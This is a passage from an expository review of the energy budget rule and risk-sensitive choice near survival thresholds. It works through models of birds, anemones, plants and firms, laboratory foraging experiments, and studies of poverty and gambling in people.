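Biologists call a bird that takes the variable source risk-prone, but the term can be misleading. In *The two faces of risk*, Autzen (2023) distinguishes risk as variation from risk as the possibility of harm. A bird that expects to have 90 units and gambles accepts more variation to make its death less likely, so it is risk-prone only in the first sense.

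### The cost of a wrong choice

The last column of the table shows how much the choice of source affects survival. Just above or just below the threshold, choosing the wrong source lowers the bird's probability of survival by almost 0.5. At an expected reserve of 200, the reduction is about 3 in 10 million, so in this model the bird can in practice choose almost freely, even though one option is still strictly better.

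Small risks of starvation add up over many nights, as small risks of predation do. A bird that expected to have 140 units and chose the variable source on a hundred nights would have only a 10% chance of surviving them all. With an expected reserve of 200 units, making the same wrong choice on a hundred nights would carry a total risk of death of about 3 in 100,000.

An error can also make little difference to survival because the animal is nearly certain to die anyway. The bird that expects to have 40 units loses almost nothing by choosing the wrong source, because neither is likely to save it. It has no survival slack, even though its choice makes as little difference as that of a bird with 160 units. A biologist who measures slack by how much errors reduce survival therefore also needs to know the animal's chance of surviving.

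Lim and colleagues use these differences to defend the energy budget rule, which has had limited support from experiments. They argue that a mismatch between the rule and an animal's behaviour counts against the rule only where the wrong choice would have harmed the animal. Far from the threshold, natural selection has little effect on whether animals prefer the steady source, the variable source or neither. This defence is reasonable, but it also limits what the rule can explain. An animal that took the steady source when it expected to have 200 would not confirm the rule either, because the model allows almost any behaviour there.

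### Time left before dusk

The survival threshold is sharp only at dusk, because earlier in the day a bird with too little energy can still find more, and one with enough can still lose some. Suppose a bird needs 100 units at dusk to survive the night and gains an average of 5 units an hour, with independent hourly gains that have a standard deviation of 10. Over four hours, it gains 20 units on average, with a standard deviation of 20. A bird with 80 units then has a 50% chance of surviving the night if four hours remain before dusk, a 7% chance if one hour remains, and no chance if it is already dusk.

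The value of a little extra food also changes with the bird's reserves. With four hours left, 10 more units raise the chance of survival by 4 percentage points for a bird that has 40, by 19 for one that has 80, and by 9 for one that has 100. The chance of survival, plotted against reserves, is an S-shaped curve that steepens towards dusk and becomes a step at dusk. Houston and Rosenström point out that researchers have found S-shaped utility curves in monkeys drinking sugar solution and attributed them to the way nerve cells respond. An energy threshold could produce the same shape, so the curve alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Economists have also proposed S-shaped curves for people in poverty.

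The curve changes again when the bird must survive several nights. A bird that ends the day with barely enough energy to survive the night will start the next day with almost none, so energy above the threshold now has value. The more days there are to come, the more the step becomes a curve that rises more slowly as energy increases.

Houston and Rosenström object to the view that animals choosing between steady and variable food are satisficing. If only one night matters, a bird that maximises its chance of survival is indifferent between all reserves above the amount it needs for that night, just as a satisficing bird would be. If many nights matter, the maximising bird keeps feeding past that amount, while the satisficing bird stops unless its standard also takes account of the days ahead.

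The rule also predicts the order of an animal's choices. A bird that expects to fall short should take the variable source. If it gets nothing, it is further below its threshold and has even more reason to gamble, so it should never return to the steady source just because a gamble failed. Many animals switch after a loss, which suggests they follow some other rule, at least in those experiments.

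### Starving by day and breeding later

A bird needs enough reserves at dusk to survive the night, but it can also starve during the day. Lim and colleagues describe models with both limits, in which a bird that expects to fall short by dusk may still do better with the steady food source, especially if its reserves are dangerously low and it has hours left to find food. An early run of bad luck with the variable source would kill it. As dusk approaches, the daytime limit matters less, and the bird should become more willing to gamble. Two birds with equally poor prospects for the night might therefore have to make opposite choices, depending on the time of day and how close each is to immediate starvation.

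Energy can also determine whether an animal that survives is able to breed. Houston and Rosenström describe an animal for which survival is worth 5 units of expected reproductive success, and having enough energy to breed now is worth 2 more. Suppose it needs 100 units of energy to survive and 120 to breed as well, and must choose among three sources that each average 115. A fixed source always gives 115, so the animal survives but can't breed now, which is worth 5. A moderately variable source gives 105 or 125 with equal probability, so the animal always survives and breeds half the time, which is worth 6 on average. A highly variable source gives 90 or 140 with equal probability, so the animal dies half the time, and the average value is 3.5. The moderately variable source is therefore best, although an animal following the energy budget rule would choose the fixed one. Andrew Hurly proposed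 a model with two thresholds to explain why rufous hummingbirds preferred a source of intermediate variability.

Slack that seems almost unlimited when only survival counts can disappear if the animal must also reach a second energy threshold to breed. In the earlier table, choosing the variable source would reduce the survival chance of a bird that could expect 190 units by only about 3 in a million. If the bird needed 200 units to breed, the fixed source would give it no chance of breeding, while the variable source would give it a 31% chance. A biologist who counted offspring as well as survival would therefore expect it to choose the variable source.

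Being well fed can favour either the less variable or the more variable food, depending on what the model includes. Autzen compares two models from 1991 by John McNamara and colleagues, in which an animal forages without interruption and can starve at any moment. In one, where only survival counts, an animal whose food intake exceeds its expenditure on average should always take the less variable food. If its intake falls short on average, it should take the less variable food when its reserves are high, but may do better with the more variable food when they are low.

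The other model includes breeding, which requires the animal to reach a certain level of reserves. If average intake is below expenditure, the animal should always gamble. If intake exceeds expenditure, it should play safe when its reserves are low and gamble when they are high. At high reserves, the chance to breed sooner is worth the extra risk because the animal might die from some other cause before it can breed. The greater this background risk of death, the more it should gamble. In the model without breeding, this risk doesn't affect the choice, because it is the same whatever the animal eats.

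Hunger alone therefore doesn't determine whether an animal should gamble. Houston and Rosenström object to the popular view, extended from the energy budget rule, that people and animals should take risks whenever they are far from a desired goal. The rule applies only when there is a threshold and a gamble offers the best chance of crossing it.

### Working backwards from dusk

When choices depend on reserves, time and future opportunities, a single formula is rarely enough. Biologists instead use state-dependent dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the period. They assign a value to every final state, find the best action just before the end, and use the resulting values to find the best action one step earlier.

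In a small example, a bird needs 3 units of energy at dusk. Each hour, a fixed source gives it 1 unit, and a variable source gives it 2 units or nothing with equal probability. It uses no energy until night.

With one hour left, a bird with 2 units is certain to survive if it takes the fixed source and has a 50% chance if it takes the variable one. A bird with 1 unit can survive only by taking the variable source, which also gives it a 50% chance. A bird with 3 units will survive and a bird with none will die, whichever source they take.

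These values determine the best choice an hour earlier. If a bird with 1 unit takes the fixed source, it will have 2 units for the last hour and is certain to survive. If it takes the variable source, it is equally likely to have 3 units, with which it is certain to survive, or still have 1, with which it has a 50% chance. Its overall chance is therefore 75%, which is 25 percentage points lower than with the fixed source. Repeating the calculation for every reserve level and hour gives the following table.

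| Reserve | Three hours left | Two hours left | One hour left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | Either source | Either source | Either source |
| 2 units | Either source | Either source | Fixed; the other costs 50 points |
| 1 unit | Either source | Fixed; the other costs 25 points | Variable; the other costs 50 points |
| None | Fixed; the other costs 25 points | Either source; both give 50% | Doomed |

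With two hours left, the bird with 2 units can gamble without lowering its chance of survival, because if it gets nothing it can still take the fixed source in the last hour. If it still has 2 units with one hour left, the same gamble halves its chance of survival. Part of its slack is therefore time to correct a mistake. When its reserve and the hours left add up to exactly 3, the bird is at the edge of the states from which it can be sure of surviving, and it stays there only by taking the fixed source.

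In real applications, the final values usually include reproduction. Houston, Fromhage and McNamara, in *A general framework for modelling trade-offs in adaptive behaviour*, describe reproductive value as a common currency for comparing an action's effects on energy, injury, death and breeding. An animal's reproductive value is roughly the number of descendants it can expect to contribute from its present state onwards.

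In 1986, McNamara and Houston defined the cost of an error in terms of expected reproductive success. The cost is *c* = *U*\* − *U*, where *U*\* is the animal's expected reproductive success if it takes the best action now, and *U* is its expected success if it takes another action now and acts optimally afterwards. Calculating *c* for every level of reserves shows at which levels an animal has to choose correctly and at which errors hardly matter.

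The following year they assumed that animals misjudge these values, so that expensive errors are rare and cheap ones common. A later version of this idea gives the probability of choosing the worse of two options as

π(*c*) = e^(−*βc*)/(1 + e^(−*βc*)),

where a larger *β* means a more accurate animal. With *β* = 10, the bird that expects to have 90 units at dusk, for which the wrong source costs 0.31 of its chance of survival, would choose it 4% of the time. The bird that expects to have 140 would choose it 44% of the time. If the cost is zero, the formula predicts that the animal picks each option half the time.

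Lim and colleagues object to this last prediction. If two options are equally good, natural selection does not favour an even split over a habit of always choosing one of them. Animals far from the edge could choose at random, or they could have strong and consistent preferences that don't affect their survival or reproduction. Consistent behaviour there is therefore not enough to show that an animal is optimising survival.

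Selection also acts on rules that animals use in many situations. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, argue that a rule's performance should be judged by reproductive success, and that some bad decisions may be side effects of good rules. For instance, a bird might keep choosing the steady source at 90 units because its rule works well on the far more common days when it expects to have enough. It would then violate the energy budget rule and probably die, even if its own rule was the best one available over its whole life.

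### How much fat to carry

Higginson, McNamara and Houston (2016), in *Fatness and fitness*, used dynamic programming to calculate how much energy an animal should store. In their basic model, the animal chooses at every time step whether to forage or rest in a safe refuge, so as to minimise its total risk of death. When it forages, it has a 40% chance of finding food and a 1 in 10,000 chance of being attacked by a predator. Fat slows the animal down, so a predator is three times as likely to kill an animal with the largest possible reserve as one with none. The animal starves if its reserve runs out.

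In the model by Higginson and colleagues, the animal should forage when its reserve is at or below 19 units of energy and rest when it is above that threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces survival steeply, whereas raising it by the same amount reduces survival only slightly.

The asymmetry arises because the chance of a run of bad luck falls rapidly with its length. A foraging animal in this model has an 8% chance of finding nothing for five steps in a row, a 0.6% chance for ten steps and a 0.004% chance for twenty. The first few units of fat therefore greatly reduce the animal's risk of starvation, while later units reduce it very little. The danger from predators increases only gradually with each unit.

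Suppose, as a simplification, that each unit of fat lasts one time step and that each additional unit adds the same small risk of predation. At the best reserve, one more unit raises the risk of predation by as much as it lowers the risk of starvation. Storing 5 units too few then increases the total risk of death nearly six times as much as storing 5 too many, and storing 8 too few increases it more than 17 times as much as storing 8 too many. The animal therefore has much more slack above the best reserve than below it.

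The asymmetry remained when Higginson and colleagues added famines, or made the danger from predators rise steeply with fat. In all these versions, predators killed far more animals than starvation did. Starvation was rare because the animals carried enough fat to avoid it. Rarely finding starved animals in the field therefore doesn't show that the risk of starvation has no influence on behaviour, or that the animals could safely eat less.

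Animals that all follow the best policy still differ in how much fat they carry, because some are luckier in finding food. In the model, an animal's reserve at one moment is a poor predictor of its reserve much later. This variation can look like a lack of regulation even though every animal has the same threshold.

If switching between foraging and resting exposes the animal to predators, the policy changes to one with two thresholds. The animal starts to forage when its reserve falls to the lower threshold, starts to rest when its reserve rises to the upper one, and in between carries on with whatever it was doing. In the model this is the best way to avoid dangerous switches, but an observer who saw the animal forage one day and rest the next with the same reserve might conclude that it did not care which it did.

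The biologist John Speakman proposed that starvation sets a lower threshold for human body weight and predation sets an upper one, and that the body does not regulate its weight in between. In his theory, the upper threshold could drift once people were safe from predators, because selection no longer held it in place. In the model of Higginson and colleagues, however, a lower risk of predation raises both thresholds, which counts against the idea that only the upper one would change.

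*Foraging as an evidence accumulation process* (Davidson and El Hady, 2019) takes another approach to errors made when food is plentiful. It models a forager deciding when to leave a food patch it is depleting. Animals often stay longer than would maximise their rate of energy gain. The model reproduces this by making extra energy less valuable to the forager when food is abundant. Davidson and El Hady added this assumption to account for the long stays, however, so the fit does not independently confirm that well-fed animals care less about energy.

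### Utility functions derived from the risk of ruin

Simon's organism managed without a utility function, but in *A Utility Function Derived from a Survival Game* (1966), the economist Karl Borch derived one from the need to survive. Economists usually take a person's attitude to risk as given, but in a survival game the value of money follows from the player's need to avoid ruin.

In a simple illustrative game, a player wins 1 unit with a probability of 60% or loses 1 with a probability of 40% in each round, and is out for good on reaching zero. A player with *x* units has a 1 − (2/3)ˣ chance of never reaching zero, which is 33% with 1 unit, 87% with 5 and 98% with 10. If the player cares only about staying in the game, this chance is the utility of having *x* units.

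We can use this function to predict choices that are not part of the game. Suppose somebody offers the player a single even bet of 4 units. With 5 units, the player should refuse, because accepting would lower the chance of never being ruined from 87% to 65%. With 20 units, the player should still refuse, but accepting by mistake would hardly matter because it would lower the chance by only about 5 in 10,000.

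This derivation assumes that ruin is final, that the odds never change and that the player has no other aim. Houston and Rosenström draw a related distinction for animals between a utility function, which is fitted to an animal's choices and describes its preferences, and reproductive value, which depends on the consequences of those choices. An animal that maximises its reproductive value can also be described as maximising a utility function, but an animal with consistent preferences may still be bad at reproducing.

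*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) examines the common argument that competition leaves only firms that maximise profit. In its model, a firm has uncertain earnings, pays its owners out of a cash reserve and fails if the reserve runs out. Maximising profit means maximising the expected total of payments to the owners, with later payments counting for less. A firm that does so is certain to fail eventually, but one that keeps more of its cash may survive forever. After a long time, nearly all surviving firms could be ones that did not maximise profit.

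The earlier game shows how this can happen. Suppose the owners of a firm are impatient enough to take out everything above 10 units. Its reserve can then never exceed 10, so ten losses in a row will always ruin it. The chance of losing any particular ten rounds is only about 1 in 9,500, but such a run is bound to happen eventually if the firm keeps playing. If the firm paid out only half of its average gain, its reserve would grow on average and it would have some chance of never being ruined. But its owners would have to wait longer for their money, so this policy does not maximise profit.

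Dutta and Radner's result depends on owners preferring money now to money later, and on counting surviving firms rather than the money firms have paid out. A parent that spends its reserves on its young resembles the profit-maximising firm, because it gives up some of its own chance of survival for a return. But its young can inherit its behaviour, so such parents could become more common over generations even if they die early, whereas a firm's payments to its owners do not create more firms like it.

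## Experiments on animals close to starvation

Biologists can test the energy budget rule in an aviary by controlling how much a bird eats and letting it choose between two dishes, one that gives a steady amount of seed and one that gives a variable amount. Caraco, Martindale and Whittam published the first such test in 1980, on yellow-eyed juncos, which are small American sparrows. The same birds chose the steady dish when they could expect to eat enough for the day, and the variable dish when they could not.

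Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, followed this up with 84 experiments on four birds of a related species. Each junco lived alone at 10 °C with ten hours of light a day. It needed about 765 millet seeds a day to maintain its weight, and it ate about 163 in the first hour and a half. Caraco then withheld food for one, two or four hours before feeding the bird at a fixed hourly rate, which determined how much it could expect to eat before dark.

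In a typical experiment, one dish always held three seeds, and the other held none or six with equal probability. The bird first visited each dish 12 times, without a choice, so that it could learn what they offered. It then chose freely 25 times. Caraco counted this as a preference if the bird chose the same dish at least 18 times. The table shows the results for birds that still needed 602 seeds when he took the food away.

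| Energy budget | Seeds the bird could expect | Preferred steady dish | No preference | Preferred variable dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 900 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| Balanced | 585 | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Negative | 270 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

Only two of the four birds experienced both the positive and the negative budget, and both had the positive one first. A gradual change in their preferences over the study could therefore have looked like a response to hunger. However, both birds moved back towards the steady dish when Caraco later gave them a balanced budget, which makes a gradual change less likely.

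The birds switched as the rule predicts, but gambling could not have got them the food they needed. In the negative tests, the larger reward was never more than twice the average, so even a bird that got it on every visit would have eaten at most 540 of the 602 seeds it needed. In practice, luck did not change the total at all. Kacelnik and Bateson (1996) point out in their review, *Risky Theories*, that the early junco experiments made the wait after each visit proportional to the reward, so a bird stayed on its planned budget whatever it got.

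A bird that ate fewer than 602 seeds would also have lost weight, but would not necessarily have died. How close it came to starving would have depended on how much fat it had. The experiment therefore shows that juncos gamble when food comes in too slowly, but not that they do so because it is their best chance of surviving the night. They may generally gamble when food is short, which could help in the wild, where luck does affect how much a bird eats.

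The adjusted waits made the variable dish vary in delay as well as amount. Caraco and colleagues avoided this problem in 1990 by changing the temperature instead of the feeding rate. Yellow-eyed juncos chose between a dish that always gave four seeds and a variable dish that gave one or seven with equal probability. They chose the variable dish 37% of the time at 19 °C, where they needed less energy, and 60% of the time at 1 °C.

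### Later experiments and reviews

Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed 59 papers on 28 species. In 19 studies, researchers changed the animals' energy budget and offered them variable amounts of food. The animals' preferences shifted at least somewhat in the predicted direction in 14 of these studies, but switched fully from the steady source to the variable one in only eight. Kacelnik and Bateson suspected that the true record was worse, because researchers are less likely to publish experiments that find no effect.

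Like juncos, common shrews switched in one experiment, and bumblebees became more willing to visit variable flowers when researchers removed sugar from their colony's reserves. Honeybees showed no such change when researchers removed honeycombs. Bees are an awkward test of the rule because a worker contributes to fitness through the growth of its colony, rather than by surviving the night to reproduce. Houston and Rosenström make this point about a study that measured how long individual honeybees survived without food and treated the result as the value of food to a bee.

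When the delay before food varied, instead of the amount, animals almost always preferred the variable delay, whatever their energy budget. No experiment showed a convincing switch in preference.

By 2013 the evidence for variable amounts looked weaker. Houston and Rosenström report that Kacelnik and El Mouden found the predicted switch in 10 of 35 studies (29%), compared with 42% of the studies in the 1996 review.

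Kacelnik and Bateson also considered an explanation based on memory. On this account, an animal remembers rewards imprecisely, with an error proportional to the size of the reward, a pattern known as Weber's law. Each time it chooses, it recalls one reward from each dish and goes to the dish whose recalled reward is larger. Researchers have estimated the standard deviation of the error in starlings at about 40% of the reward.

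If juncos had the same memory, they would remember seven seeds as more than four about 82% of the time, and one seed as more than four about 3% of the time. They would therefore choose the variable dish 43% of the time. This is close to the 37% that Caraco and colleagues observed at 19 °C, and it requires no benefit from avoiding variation. But the same calculation gives 43% at 1 °C, where the birds chose the variable dish 60% of the time. Kacelnik and Bateson accepted that only the theory based on energy needs explained why hunger or cold should affect the choice.

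The memory account has since faced other problems. It predicts that animals will always prefer the steady amount when the variable source has two equally likely outcomes that average to that amount. Houston and Rosenström list experiments on eight species, including pigeons, rats and gorillas, in which animals preferred the variable amount under these conditions. Preferences also differ within a species. Rhesus macaques repeatedly chose the variable option in laboratory tests but avoided variable food when they foraged in a large enclosure. Breeding Siberian jays preferred variable food, while unrelated subordinates preferred steadier food. Houston and Rosenström conclude that no simple general account explains these choices, either by mechanism or by evolutionary advantage.

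### Replies to the failed tests

Lim and colleagues accept one defence of the energy budget rule, which is that many of the rule's failures involved animals too large to be in danger. A small bird can starve in a single winter night, but a pigeon can live at 75% to 80% of its normal weight for long periods. The pigeon has no need to gamble if a short laboratory session barely changes its reserves.

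Kacelnik and Bateson found some support for this defence, since small bird species were more likely to switch than large ones. But all the experiments on variable delays had used larger species, so the type of variation, rather than body size, might explain the failures. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing small birds with variable delays and large birds with variable amounts. The defence also predicts that a pigeon should start to gamble once its reserves are low enough. Until someone finds the level at which this happens, any failure in a large species can be attributed to its size, whether or not size was the cause.

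Another defence is that the animals did not know the odds. If a source has two outcomes with probabilities *p* and *q*, the observed share of each after *n* trials has a standard error of √(*pq*/*n*). To estimate the probabilities to within *d* with 95% confidence, an animal needs *n* = *pq*(1.96/*d*)² trials. If the outcomes are equally likely and *d* is 0.1, that is 96 trials.

The juncos in the 1990 experiment had far less experience. They had eight compulsory visits to the variable dish on each of three days, so a bird that otherwise always chose the steady dish would have visited the variable one only 24 times. Many birds behaved much the same on all three days, so they had apparently settled on a preference after eight visits. Eight visits would give them only about 43% confidence of being within 0.1 of the true probability.

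This objection applies to the successful tests as well as to a pigeon's failure to switch. If juncos could not have known the odds, their switch is not good evidence that they weighed them. Researchers can, however, check what an animal has learnt without relying on its choices. Kacelnik and Bateson suggest giving a bird extra seeds and seeing whether it pauses after eating the number it expected. If a bird paused at the right number but still did not gamble when short of food, that would be evidence against the rule.

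Lim and colleagues argue that selection is weak far from the threshold, which amounts to a graded version of the rule. In support, they cite a review by Sharoni Shafir, who found that the strength of animals' preferences varied continuously. But Shafir attributed the strength of a preference to the amount of variation relative to the average, and only its direction to the energy budget. Continuous variation in preference strength is therefore not specific evidence for the graded rule.

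Caraco's experiments provide a harder test. Suppose, in favour of the rule, that he had not adjusted the waits and that a bird with fewer than 602 seeds would have died. In the riskiest of the positive tests, a bird that always chose the variable dish would have averaged 900 seeds with a standard deviation of 67, so its chance of falling short would have been about 5 in a million. In the negative tests, it would have died whichever dish it chose. The choice would have made almost no difference to survival in either case, yet the juncos had their clearest preferences under these conditions.

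With the balanced budget, the birds could expect to end the day within 17 seeds of what they needed. The choice between dishes could have mattered a great deal, but they showed no preference in 16 of 30 experiments. Birds this close to the threshold may not have known whether they were above or below it, and so which dish was better. The graded rule still does not explain why the same birds had such strong preferences far from the threshold. Under that rule, preferences should be stronger when the choice affects survival more, and Caraco's results do not follow that pattern.

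Defenders of the theory can also argue that an experiment tested the wrong model, since models that include breeding or starvation during the day make different predictions. Kacelnik and Bateson thought this argument damaged the theory more than it helped, because researchers often can't tell in advance which model applies.

They were more sympathetic to the idea that animals rely on cues. A wild junco may use cold as a sign that it will need more energy, and might not respond if an experimenter creates the same shortage by withholding food. Researchers could test this by keeping juncos cold but feeding them generously. If the birds still gambled, they would be responding to the temperature rather than to their energy budget.

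### Closed and open economies

In many laboratory experiments, an animal's choices can't cause it to starve. An experimenter who keeps a pigeon at 80% of its free-feeding weight has to feed it after any session in which it earns too little food. Psychologists call this arrangement an open economy. In a closed economy, the animal gets all its food by working for it during the experiment.

The psychologist Steven Hursh drew attention to how much this difference affects behaviour. When each portion of food takes more work to get, animals in a closed economy tend to work harder and keep their intake up, while those in an open economy are more likely to let the amount they obtain in the experiment fall.

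Suppose a rat needs 100 pellets a day and can press a lever at most 5,000 times a day. In a closed economy, it has to use a fifth of that capacity if each pellet takes 10 presses. At 20 presses per pellet, it has to press 2,000 times, and at 50 it has to press as often as it can. If each pellet took more than 50 presses, the rat would slowly starve. In an open economy, at 20 presses per pellet, the same rat could stop after 1,000 presses, having earned 50 pellets, and receive the other 50 free.

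An experimenter can directly change a rat's slack in a closed economy by changing the number of lever presses required for each pellet. Adding free food after the session restores slack without changing the lever, the pellets or the number of presses required. This allows a more direct study of the edge and interior claims than comparing a junco with a pigeon, because the same animal can be tested with different amounts of slack.

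An animal may work harder in a closed economy simply because it is hungrier, without knowing that no other food is coming. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could compare animals that start the session equally hungry but have learnt to expect different amounts of food after it. If only hunger matters, they should work equally hard at first.

A closed economy also does not guarantee the switch that the energy budget rule predicts. Kacelnik and Bateson list two studies in which grey jays earned all their food in the experiment and chose between sources that differed in how much the work required for each pellet varied. The researchers changed the average work required and, in the second study, also the temperature and day length. The jays preferred the more variable source throughout. However, pellet size did not vary, and animals tend to prefer variable delays and work requirements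 whatever their energy budget. Small birds choosing between variable amounts of food in a closed economy would be a better test of the rule.

### Pea roots and sea anemones

Plants can favour one place over another by growing more roots there. In 2016 Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh divided each pea plant's roots between two pots with the same average nutrient level. The level was constant in one pot and variable in the other. When the average was low, the plants grew more roots in the variable pot, and when it was high, they grew more in the constant one.

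The energy budget rule predicts this switch, which here occurred in organisms without a nervous system. To explain it, Dener and colleagues grew other plants at various constant nutrient levels and measured how well they did. The results followed an S-shaped curve. At low nutrient levels the curve steepened, so a plant would gain more from a rich period than it lost from an equally poor one. At high levels the curve flattened out, so a plant would lose more from the poor period than it gained from the rich one.

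Houston and Rosenström accept that the peas responded to variation but not that they responded in the best way. In the model behind the energy budget rule, only the total amount of food a bird finds matters, not when it finds it. But a plant that has rich soil early on can grow more roots, which affects how much it can take up later. Two plants that receive the same total nutrients in a different order could therefore have different chances of reproducing, so a curve measured at constant nutrient levels does not show what a plant should do when nutrients vary over time.

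*Molecular tuning of sea anemone stinging* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2023) calculates a best policy for stinging and then compares it with behaviour. Sea anemones sting with venomous barbs that they can use only once and then have to regrow. *Nematostella vectensis* lives buried in mud and stings passing prey. *Exaiptasia diaphana* lives in the open, where algae inside its body supply it with food by photosynthesis, and it stings mainly to defend itself.

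In their model, an anemone chooses the fraction *a* of its barbs to fire. In the version they simulated, it hits its target with probability 0.8*a*(2 − *a*), so each extra barb adds less than the one before. The cost of regrowing the barbs is *ca*, where *c* is the cost of firing all of them. A simplified version with a single sting shows how hunger affects the result. If success is worth *b*, the anemone should maximise

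0.8*ba*(2 − *a*) − *ca*,

which gives *a* = 1 − *c*/(1.6*b*). If a successful sting is worth as much as all the barbs cost, the anemone should fire 37.5% of them. If hunger doubles the value of prey, it should fire 69%. The value of driving off a predator does not depend on hunger, so a defensive anemone should fire the same fraction whether it is hungry or not.

The full model adds up losses and gains over many stings and makes the same qualitative predictions. In simulations, anemones that fired a random fraction of their barbs almost always reached maximum starvation within 50 stings, while those that followed the best policy practically never did.

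He and colleagues then fed both species generously for one to two weeks and gave them nothing for the next five days. *Nematostella* stung more as it got hungrier, while *Exaiptasia*'s stinging rate declined only slightly. To account for the decline, they assumed that barbs become slightly harder to regrow as an anemone starves, and fitted the size of this change to the behaviour of *Exaiptasia*. The same change improved the model's fit to *Nematostella*, which gives the assumption some independent support.

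The prediction for a hunting anemone depends on whether the value of prey or the cost of barbs rises faster with hunger. In the simplified version, the best fraction stays at 37.5% if both double. If the cost rises faster, a hungry anemone should sting less. A steep enough rise in cost could also reverse the prediction in He and colleagues' full model, although they considered such a rise less realistic. Because these costs were not measured separately, the experiment supports the direction of the response more strongly than its exact size.

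The anemones were also not near death, since He and colleagues assumed that even the hungriest were only halfway to maximum starvation. Their results are therefore evidence about animals well short of the limit of survival, where a hunting anemone could presumably have survived a few days of stinging too much or too little. If its response to hunger is close to the best one, natural selection may have shaped behaviour even that far from the limit. But the comparison involves only two species, which differ in many ways besides their source of food.

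### Thresholds for torpor and for leaving an egg

A reviewer of Caraco's paper suggested that birds in a habitat where food is always scarce might do better by using less energy instead of gambling. Hummingbirds can do this at night by entering torpor, a state in which their body temperature and energy use fall sharply. In 2021 Eberts and colleagues reported that hummingbirds outside the migration season enter torpor when their fat drops to a critical level. During migration they may enter torpor even with plenty of fat, which saves fuel for the journey.

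Entering torpor when energy reserves fall to a critical level seems to be a response to the risk of starvation, since a hummingbird that stays warm below that level may run out of energy before morning. But fat birds also enter torpor, so saving energy is not always an emergency measure. A researcher could not conclude that a torpid hummingbird was close to starvation without knowing how much fat it had and what time of year it was.

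Penguins fast while they incubate an egg on land. If a bird's partner is late returning from the sea, the bird abandons the egg when its own body mass falls to a threshold. It could stay longer, but it needs enough energy to reach the sea and find food, so the threshold is well above the mass at which it would die.

A penguin that abandons its egg at a sharp threshold may not be leaving at the best time. Suppose one more day on the egg adds 0.05 to the number of chicks it can expect to raise this year, because its partner may return. If it survives, it can expect to raise three more chicks in later years. It should then stay if the extra day raises its risk of death by less than 0.05/3, or about 1.7 percentage points. If it left as soon as the added risk reached 0.1 percentage points a day, its threshold would be just as sharp, but it would leave while staying was still worth the risk.

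Researchers can tell whether a threshold is in the right place only if they estimate how survival and breeding would change if the animal switched earlier or later. Kacelnik and Bateson noted that nobody had such an estimate for the juncos in the cold. Under the energy budget rule, a bird short of energy should always choose the variable dish, but the juncos chose it only 60% of the time. Without knowing how much each choice affected their survival, we can't tell whether the other 40% were harmful mistakes or made no difference.

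## Studies of people close to subsistence

Researchers can ask people about their needs, whereas biologists have to work out how close a junco is to running short of food. Researchers have tested whether people start to gamble when they can no longer meet their needs, and whether scarcity makes people's choices more consistent, as an optimiser's would be. Few of the participants were in danger of starving, although some were farmers who regularly ran short of food.

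The evidence on poverty and risk looks contradictory. Du Buisson de Courson's doctoral thesis, *The desperation threshold* (2026), gives two examples. Among 17,000 Swedes, poorer people were less likely to choose risky investments such as shares, even allowing for how much they invested in total. But in US states with lotteries, adults in the poorest 1% of zip codes spend $600 a year on tickets on average, four times as much as those in the richest 1%. The tickets pay back only about 70 cents per dollar.

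### An S-shaped curve of need

*Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on risk taking* (De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle, 2026) accounts for both patterns with the desperation threshold model, which assumes that some basic needs are all-or-nothing. For example, a landlord can evict a tenant who has paid 90% of the rent. An extra dollar is therefore worth little to people far short of what they need, a lot to people about to reach it, and less to people who already have enough. This makes the curve of utility (the value of resources to a person) against the amount of resources S-shaped.

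Du Buisson de Courson uses the formula

*U*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) + *x*/50,

where *x* is the amount by which resources exceed the threshold and the last term counts only when *x* is positive. Suppose *x* is in hundreds of euros, and a person must choose between €400 for sure and a 50% chance of €800. If she is €600 below the threshold, the sure sum leaves her €200 short, with a utility of 0.12. The gamble leaves her either €200 above the threshold or still €600 below it, with an average utility of 0.46, so she should gamble. If she starts at the threshold, the sure sum gives her 1.06 and the gamble only 0.83.

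The next table gives the sure sum she would value as much as the gamble, according to the same formula. The last column shows how many times she would gamble if she made the choice seven times, with sure sums from €100 to €700.

| Resources relative to the threshold | Sure sum worth as much as the gamble | Gambles accepted out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| €800 below | €690 | 6 |
| €600 below | €585 | 5 |
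| €400 below | €415 | 4 |
| €200 below | €245 | 2 |
| At the threshold | €140 | 1 |
| €200 above | €195 | 1 |
| €500 above | €385 | 3 |
| €1,000 above | €400 | 3 or 4 |

Risk-taking is lowest around the threshold and rises on both sides, in a V-shape. People below the threshold don't necessarily gamble, because someone who is only €200 short can get past it with a modest sure sum. The energy budget rule has the same logic, but with a sudden step from death to survival instead of an S-shaped curve.

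The model also predicts that poor people will differ more in their risk-taking than rich people do. Two people with the same low income may have different needs, so that one is just above her threshold and avoids risk while the other is well below his and gambles. Among people with thousands of euros to spare, such differences in need hardly affect risk-taking.

The article came out online in February 2026, before its print publication in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which usually prints critics' replies alongside such articles.

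### A year of surveys in France and the UK

In *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025) had already tested the model on 232 French and 240 British adults. The participants filled in a monthly survey for a year, starting in September 2022. Each time, they made the seven choices described above, with imaginary money. On average, they accepted 2.3 of the seven gambles, so most were cautious.

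The study measured resources in two ways. The objective measure compared a household's monthly income with its unavoidable costs, such as rent and energy. The subjective measure combined people's own estimates of their risk of becoming destitute, losing a suitable home or losing a suitable job. The two measures were only weakly correlated (0.27).

De Courson and colleagues found clear support for the predicted V-shape in only one of four analyses. For each measure of resources, they fitted two straight lines joined at a bend. With the subjective measure, risk-taking fell as resources rose up to the bend and increased after it. The slope was 19 times as steep below the bend as above it, but only 3.9% of the answers lay below the bend. With the objective measure, there was no clear slope below the bend. They also tried smooth curves, which did not fit significantly better than a straight line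 with either measure.

The prediction about differences among the poor had more support. People who found it "very difficult" to manage financially varied 35% more in their risk-taking than everyone else. Both extremes of risk-taking were more common among the 5% of answers that indicated the fewest resources, although the increase in frequent gambling was statistically significant only with the subjective measure of resources.

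| Group of answers | Refused every gamble | Accepted more than four |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17.4% | 6% |
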